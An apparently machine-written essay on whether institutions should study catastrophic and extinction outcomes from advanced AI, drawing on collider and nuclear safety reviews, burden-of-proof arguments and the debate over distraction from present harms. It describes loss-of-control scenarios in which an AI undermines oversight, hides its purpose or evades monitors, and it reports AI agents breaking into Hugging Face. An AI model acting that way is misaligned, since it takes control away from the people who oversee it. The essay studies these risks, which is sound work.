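# Whether and how institutions should study worst-case outcomes from advanced AI

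## What worst-case AI outcomes are and who began studying them

In the study of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a worst-case scenario is a hypothetical chain of events in which AI leads to catastrophe, such as mass death, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction, or a permanent loss of people's say over their own future. The press often calls this a doomsday scenario. Universities opened the first research centres for such outcomes between 2005 and 2012, and governments began setting up institutes to test AI models in late 2023. People still disagree about whether the subject should have its own institutions. Supporters think outcomes this bad deserve study even if they are unlikely. Critics regard the scenarios as guesswork, a distraction from harms AI already causes, or a story that suits the companies building the technology.

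### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm that is very large and affects much of the world, but that humanity could survive. Sources disagree on how large the harm must be. *Extinction of the human species* lists two thresholds, one from Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and one from the Global Challenges Foundation of a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also settles on about a tenth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples of sufficient harm. The highest of these thresholds is more than a hundred times the lowest, so two institutes can both claim to study global catastrophe but mean quite different events.

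An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The US Congress left the second half of that definition out of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definition covers only outcomes that "would result in human extinction" (as quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). An agency that worked strictly from the act's definition would not treat a future in which people survive but can never recover as existential.

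In the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) split existential risk into three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible collapse means that survivors can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may be numerous, healthy and rich.

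Loss of control is a different kind of term because it names a possible cause of catastrophe without specifying how bad the result is. It describes a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reserves the phrase for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out. The international report lists three conditions for loss of control: the AI system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The report judged that current systems fell well short on ability. That judgment predates July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository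 of AI models, so it needs checking against newer evidence.

### Why a million deaths and extinction are different subjects

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, and the outbreak kills a million people. That is lower than any death toll in the definitions above. Researchers can also study such an outbreak with existing tools, because epidemics of that size have happened and left records. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how much more AI would help an attacker than textbooks and search engines would.

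Nuclear war is the usual example of collapse. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a US research organisation known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, describes one such case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* With an engineer and a mathematician, he considered an AI that somehow fires all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. They concluded that some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight). The research question then becomes whether the survivors keep enough knowledge, organisation and industry to rebuild. Death tolls aren't enough to settle this because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures. A failure to recover by a given date also doesn't prove that recovery will never come.

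A claim that AI could cause extinction also requires an account of how the last people would die. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer's team estimated that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but ended up less sure. They thought a combination of pathogens might approach total lethality, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could also make the planet uninhabitable. In every case the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, win human help while hiding its purpose, and keep running once there were no people to maintain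 it. This is the judgement of three people in an opinion article, and other analysts might list different requirements. But none of these four requirements has to be met for AI to help kill a million people, so evidence that it could do that is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula. Let C be an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be any of the three permanent endpoints, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then:

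P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

They offer no estimates, but invented numbers can illustrate the formula. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of recovering from it is 95 per cent, the first term is 0.5 per cent. The last term covers permanent loss without any preceding disaster, such as slow disempowerment. The formula can roughly guide the design of a research programme. Work on preventing attacks lowers P(C), and work on survival and rebuilding raises Q, but a body that does only these two things may contribute nothing on the last term.

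### The main routes to catastrophe

Researchers mostly examine four routes, and they overlap.

People could misuse AI to make weapons, especially biological ones, because a model that helps develop treatments may also help make a pathogen more dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that he considers human misuse the higher risk over the next year or two (Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*).

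People could lose control of an AI system if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend and works around those who try to stop it. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, Associated Press, in CityNews, 2026) retells Bostrom's old example of a machine that is told to make paper clips and converts the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

AI could also start a war between states, for instance by hacking the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. According to CityNews, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that safeguards in nuclear command and control ruled this out for now, but that this could change if militaries added AI to the decision chain.

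Gradual disempowerment happens when firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until people have no practical way to take those decisions back. It can happen without an attack or an AI that rebels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, counts gradual disempowerment as a form of loss of control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses its loss-of-control chapter on systems that actively undermine oversight.

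Researchers disagree about how much intention these routes require. Vermeer's team held that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe needs no hostility, since badly specified goals, careless organisations and competitive pressure can each cause it. They disagree partly because Vermeer's team considered only extinction, while the Sienickis also considered collapse and disempowerment. The remaining disagreement is over whether eliminating everyone would ever be useful to a machine with an unrelated goal, such as making paper clips. Nobody has observed anything that settles this.

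### Who began studying them

People have told stories about the end of the world since antiquity, but in most of them humanity carries on, on Earth or in an afterlife. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the first mention of self-improving machines causing human extinction to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* of 1863, which he later worked into his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, cited *Erewhon* when he raised the possibility of machines taking control. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced similar worries. These were remarks by individuals, and no organisation grew out of them for decades.

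The first organisations concerned with human survival dealt with the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and put the Doomsday Clock on its cover two years later. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the cold war, began in 1957 and did groundwork for several arms-control treaties. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of nuclear winter. Beard and Bronson think this may be when scientific concern about existential risk most directly influenced policy, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called Sagan a major influence. But the modelling looked primitive even at the time, and Sagan drew criticism for presenting the idea in a Sunday supplement before the paper came out. Both supporters and sceptics of founding an institute for AI catastrophe can therefore cite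 this episode.

A small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which concentrates on AI, was founded in 2000. Research centres for extinction-level threats in general came later. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century in 2003, and he helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

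Most of the public first encountered the subject on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same rank. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These three companies are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable AI models of their time. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism. This made it easy for people with quite different fears to sign, but it also leaves readers with little to test.

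In late 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks (some are now called "security" institutes). As the field gained official money and attention, its definition began to matter more, because it affects who counts as an expert and whom officials consult. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) shows that researchers often define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias or privacy.

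In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and the argument reached the front pages. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the scenarios as science fiction that helps the companies recruit. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", slang for a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, ranging from 10 to 99.99 per cent. The estimates differ partly because some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control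 over society, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### What a founder, funder or judge has to decide

Anyone founding, funding, hosting or assessing an institution for this work first has to decide whether the work is worth doing. That depends partly on its value of information, meaning how much a study can be expected to improve a later decision. It also depends on what else the same people and money could do.

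Another question is who should study worst-case AI outcomes, since universities, non-profits, frontier developers and government institutes have different access to AI models and different reasons to shade their findings. The methods are also open to argument, including expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. So are the rules on publication, because a good description of a catastrophe can be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

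The last question is whether preparation can wait for a disaster. Russell told AFP that it may take "a massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster to get governments to act". In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In debates about AI, a warning shot is an AI-caused event short of global catastrophe that raises concern about worse ones. If such events reliably produced preparedness (plans, powers, people and equipment put in place before the next disaster), a cautious funder might keep the money and wait. Nobody could learn from extinction, so the case for waiting depends on a smaller disaster happening first and on people learning the right lesson from it in time.

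## Why an unlikely disaster can deserve a dedicated body

The case for a body that studies worst-case AI outcomes can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. It rests on an ordinary rule of safety work, that the more damage a failure would do, the less likely it must be before people can stop worrying about it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applied this rule to AI after the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price, a philosopher, is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so he isn't neutral on whether such centres should exist.

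### Why the burden of proof is uneven

Someone judging a possible danger can make two mistakes. They can dismiss a danger that is real (a false negative) or guard against one that isn't (a false positive). The two are rarely equally harmful. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks, because sending home a patient who is having one is much worse. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. In both cases, the amount of proof required depends on which mistake would do more harm.

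Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk from AI could lead to everyone's death, while studying a risk that turns out not to be real would waste money and some capable people's time. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss the risk. An expert who thinks extinction from AI is nonsense still has to ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that chance is low enough given the stakes.

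To give a sense of how low, he uses commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. But there is no agreed equivalent of a flight for AI. It could be a model release, a year of operation or the whole history of the technology, and one in 10 million per release is a very different standard from one in 10 million for all time.

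Pilots have good checklists because earlier pilots crashed. A new technology has no record of accidents to learn from, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Price suggests some rules of thumb for this situation, which are that decision makers should listen to the people with the most relevant expertise, expect to dislike what they hear, and ignore attacks on the experts' motives unless the attacks bear on their credibility.

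Someone has to be responsible for studying the worst outcomes from AI. Hospitals and airlines have people whose job is to look for hazards, but in 2023 Price could find no institution with that job for AI. He therefore argued that the duty fell for the time being on scientific journals, national academies and anyone else with influence over the debate. Governments have since opened AI safety institutes, which weakens his premise but doesn't remove it, since an institute can test models for hacking skills without anyone there studying human extinction.

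### The *Challenger* case

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather the night before had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned their managers of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, the engineers argued for hours against flying. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials challenged them on a conference call, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers overruled their engineers.

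NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, surveyed NASA engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and two were lost, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate.

The thousandfold gap shows how wrong a confident low estimate can be, but the case differs from AI in two important ways. The engineers knew the seals well and could name the part that would fail, while AI researchers who warn of extinction are mostly talking about systems that don't exist yet. Price concedes that these researchers' link to the danger is less direct. The engineers also had nothing obvious to gain, whereas *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. That criticism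 bears on the credibility of some of the people giving the warning, since the heads of three frontier developers signed the 2023 extinction statement, but it applies much less to academics with no stake in the companies.

NASA also had safety procedures and people whose job was to assess the engineers' advice. These safeguards failed because officials responsible for launching could override the engineers' warning. Anyone citing *Challenger* in favour of a new AI body should therefore explain who would have to heed its warnings.

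### Why too few people may pay for the work

There is also an economic argument for public or charitable funding. Published knowledge about how advanced AI could fail closely fits the definition of a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and its provider can't easily keep anyone from using it. If a company discovers that a training method produces models that hide their goals, and publishes the finding, every rival can avoid the method for free. The company pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. It may even end up worse off if the method was its own.

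States face a similar problem. Suppose a study costs 10 million dollars and reduces risk by an amount worth 100 million to the world. A country that receives 5 per cent of the benefit would gain only 5 million, so it would lose money by paying for the study alone, even though the world would come out 90 million ahead. If twenty countries each received that share, each could wait indefinitely for the others to pay.

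Still, a country with 15 per cent of the benefit would pay for the study alone, so the argument is weaker for the United States or China than for Belgium. Companies also have good commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so the shortage of research should be worst for disasters that customers wouldn't notice in time and whose victims courts couldn't compensate. And although a public good needs a funder, the economics doesn't show that the money should go to a dedicated body rather than to scattered university teams.

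### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose a careful report has already found the risk to be tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that may not be the end of the matter. The report's figure is the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound, and its authors may be wrong about that. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

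P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers the cases where the report is right, and the second covers those where it has a hidden flaw, which the report itself can't fully account for.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the report's own estimate, so it makes up nearly all of the total risk. There is then little point in refining the report's estimate, and it would be more useful to pay someone else to look for a flaw in the argument.

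A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers aren't bad enough to retract, although physics may have a lower error rate than medicine. The flaw can be in the calculation, in the model, or in the theory behind both. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't have corrected the error, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside.

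The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their own example, which brings the total to about one in a million, but they admit that people have very little idea what the value should be. If this chance were one in a million, the flaw term in the example above would shrink to one in a billion and no longer dominate. So the formula can show that a low estimate is less reassuring than it looks, but it can't provide the right estimate.

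A small allowance for error barely moves a middling estimate such as 10 per cent. It lowers an estimate close to certainty for the same reason that it raises a tiny one. In the AI debate, the formula therefore counts against both the claim that catastrophe is impossible and the 99.99 per cent estimate at the top of the range that Axios collected.

### Los Alamos and the burning atmosphere

Scientists faced this kind of judgement during the Manhattan Project, when some physicists worried that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat from the fusion would spread the reaction through the entire atmosphere. Edward Teller gave the problem to his colleague Emil Konopinski, according to a 1991 interview with the physicist Hans Bethe quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. The calculation compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy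 that hot air would lose as radiation. A 1946 report by three project scientists concluded that the losses always outweighed the gains, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The report used the more dangerous assumption wherever data were lacking. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

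This review was not independent, because the people who did it were working on the bomb and secrecy kept outsiders from checking it. The written report dates from the year after the first test, and it isn't clear how closely it follows the reasoning the scientists relied on beforehand.

The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the 1946 analysis that would yield such a number. He asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton did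 mean the figure, he was prepared to accept that risk, apparently without consulting the public.

The physics has held up. But in 1954 the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers understood the theory but had left an important reaction out of their model. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. So excellent physicists with every reason to be careful could still get a dangerous calculation badly wrong.

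### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. After some public alarm, the laboratory's director appointed four outside physicists to examine whether the collider might destroy the Earth. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), considered three scenarios: a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

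A strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions all held, and the reviewers gave reasons to doubt each one. They also noted that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been producing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for about five billion years without destroying it. The reviewers found no reason to delay the collider, but they expressly declined to say how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable.

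They had been less reserved in their first version. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected that it called an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error", and they removed such remarks. A CERN panel led by Alvaro de Rujula had meanwhile put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, a run that long would more likely than not destroy the planet. Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths, more than any government would knowingly accept for a physics experiment.

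These were upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. He objected to the process. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again using the corrected one. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that the Brookhaven and CERN papers each identified a substantial problem in the other's analysis, even though both judged the collider safe. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument it relied on had another flaw. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because people on destroyed planets aren't around to report the opposite result. Ord and colleagues report that the corrected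 limit on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, relied more on its own physicists to review the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management commissioned two panels, which reported in 2003 and 2008. One of the first panel's six members was a CERN physicist, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on attempts to stop the collider in court. The second panel's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four from CERN's theory division and one from an institute in Moscow.

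The president of CERN's governing council then asked for an independent opinion. Five members of the council's Scientific Policy Committee, Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, provided it in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. According to CERN, all 20 members of the committee came from outside the laboratory and agreed with the findings. This was a real check, and more than Los Alamos had. But the committee's regular job is to advise CERN, and the five who examined the LSAG report closely were all physicists, none of whom specialised in judging how much risk the public should bear.

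The reasons for thinking the colliders were safe also kept changing. In 1999 the RHIC reviewers said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. The 2003 panel answered that such black holes would evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, one of the physicists most associated with that process, co-wrote a paper saying it was an open question whether the process was real, though he later said that physics would have to be very weird for it not to happen.

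The 2008 review therefore included an argument that would hold even if black holes didn't evaporate. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop such black holes, and the stars have survived.

*The Black Hole Case* calls this history "retreat and refortification" and says the physicists produced their safety arguments in response to press attention and in time for the accelerator's schedule. That seems a fair description of the timing, but the case for safety did get better. Ord and colleagues praise the later black hole analysis because it combines several arguments, so that if one fails, the next still offers protection. They still thought the LHC report shouldn't be the final word.

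The collider reviewers' best evidence was that similar collisions had long occurred in nature without destroying the Earth. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Advanced AI systems have no natural counterpart, so AI reviewers have no such record to check.

### Three objections

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are speculation presented as measurement. Governments have to set priorities, they say, and don't worry much about an alien invasion. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike because asteroids follow known physics, but AI's path depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how societies respond to them, and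 forecasters have no record of similar events to learn from.

Much of this is right, but it counts against low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can forecast AI extinction, nobody can know that its probability is close to zero, and Price's argument depends only on that doubt. But a supporter who gives this reply can't then quote Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent when asking for money. And if the percentages are unreliable, a new body should put most of its effort into questions with checkable answers, such as whether a given model can evade the people monitoring it. Structured expert elicitation may improve the percentages somewhat, but the case for study doesn't depend on that.

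The next objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses would justify studying anything. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10^17 future lives. By that estimate, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of destruction means an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Anyone can invent a scenario that seems at least that likely, so the same reasoning would justify an unlimited number of institutes.

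Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't end the world, but nobody can describe how it would. Not dropping the pencil is therefore just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. A risk deserves attention when a plausible mechanism makes disaster more likely under one choice than the other.

Requiring a plausible mechanism rules out the pencil example, but far too many scenarios would still qualify for an institute if that were the only requirement. The strangelet scenario had a plausible mechanism, and four physicists assessed it in a report. A sensible funder would pay for a short study first, and for a longer one only if the first didn't rule the scenario out. For AI, researchers can test each of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They would have to keep testing because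 the results could change with the next model, whereas the properties of a strangelet stay the same.

Perhaps existing bodies could do the work. Universities, national academies and the government AI institutes already employ people with relevant skills. The collider history supports this view. Temporary panels did the reviews without a dedicated institute, and Kent was working in an ordinary university mathematics department when he caught the Brookhaven reviewers' mistake.

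The same history shows the weaknesses of temporary panels. The laboratories chose the reviewers, and nobody was responsible for getting a correction to the officials who had relied on the error. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits in advance, to do serious research long before any risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. That is hard to arrange in the months before a machine starts up. It would be harder still for AI, because developers keep releasing new models and a single review would soon be out of date.

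Some of this work came from a dedicated centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who proposed the flawed-argument formula, all worked there. Their paper, "Probing the Improbable", concludes that the LHC needed more analysis by an interdisciplinary group, and conclusions of this kind help such institutes stay funded. "Probing the Improbable" recognises that a person assessing a risk can be biased towards finding danger as well as safety, and recommends setting a team of devil's advocates against a team trying to be objective.

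On balance, the reply supports having people do this work continuously and independently, but it doesn't show that they need a separate organization. A permanent team inside an existing university or agency would be enough if the host couldn't reassign the staff whenever its priorities changed or suppress findings it disliked. If no existing body will promise that, the case for a new one is much stronger.

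### Study is not yet a policy

Price's rule is for deciding when to take a risk seriously, and following it doesn't require pausing, licensing or banning AI development. Price says he isn't taking a side on how dangerous AI is, and he recommends only a research community that covers both short-term and long-term risks.

The argument works for study because study is fairly cheap and easy to stop. The money has other uses, the results may not change any decision, and some of them could be information hazards, but these drawbacks are small next to extinction. The argument doesn't apply as easily to a pause, which could delay medical advances or give the lead to a less careful developer. Some critics think restrictions would make an existential catastrophe more likely. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, the low bar applies to both, and the burden of proof no longer falls on one side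 alone.

Even a perfect risk estimate wouldn't settle the policy, because someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Ord and colleagues give the Large Hadron Collider as an example. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. The figure of 1,000 is only illustrative, and a different figure would change that limit.

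Proposed numerical limits on acceptable risk differ widely. Compton's was apparently three in a million, and Price's aviation comparison gives one in ten million. Kent scaled up British rules on radioactive waste and arrived at less than one in a thousand trillion per year, then made that ten million times stricter to allow for future generations. He also accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit, as long as its supporters admitted they were taking a risk and didn't call it negligible. Research can help estimate the probability of disaster and the likely costs of each policy, but governments and the public would still have to choose the limit.

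## Whether studying extinction distracts from present harms

Many researchers who study AI's present harms think that talk of extinction takes attention, money and lawmakers' time away from those harms, and that this benefits the companies responsible. Any such loss looks small compared with extinction, but it may look larger to someone the police arrested because a face recognition system misidentified them.

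The objection became prominent in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter warned of imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They argued that describing AI as if it had a mind also shifts blame from companies to their products. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs.

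*Nature*'s editors also argued in their editorial that year that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Price's reply, that the burden of proof falls on whoever dismisses the risk, doesn't answer either argument, because both could be right even if the risk is real.

Lawmakers' time is the clearest example of a limited resource. A legislature may pass only one AI law in a session. If that law covers dangers from future models, a company can support it at little immediate cost, whereas a law against wage theft through management software would cost the software's makers and users money now. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender say they think something similar happened in the summer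 of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats and had no force.

The objection combines three claims that need different evidence: that talk of extinction distracts the public, that it diverts resources from other work, and that it serves the industry.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

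- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

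Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They find most of these links unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about extinction. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy did so while playing down dangers. The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another, although a single rule may reduce both. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing racist material from training data might do nothing to keep a system under human control.

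This analysis weakens the objection without refuting it. Finding no evidence that talk of extinction causes a harm is different from finding evidence that it doesn't. Its reconstruction of the objection also requires critics to defend four effects, though one large effect would be enough. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and Bender were attacking.

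### What extinction headlines do to readers

Effects on the public are the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

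Participants in the first experiment then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third judged capability, likelihood and impact.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm than the control group did. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

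One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, which makes a drop as big as 0.42 unlikely. However, participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while those in the third rated all of them.

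These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from worrying about bias or job losses. They didn't test the effect of years of such coverage, and they took place two years before the Hugging Face break-in. Survey respondents can also rate every risk highly, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. The first two experiments included ranking questions, which are closer to such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's published test of distraction uses the ratings.

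### Money, papers and laws

There is much less evidence about resources. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. Extinction research had therefore not visibly taken attention or money away from AI ethics by then. But nobody knows what those organisations would have received without extinction research. For example, their income could have risen from 10 million to 12 million dollars even though a foundation gave an extinction institute 5 million that it would otherwise have given them.

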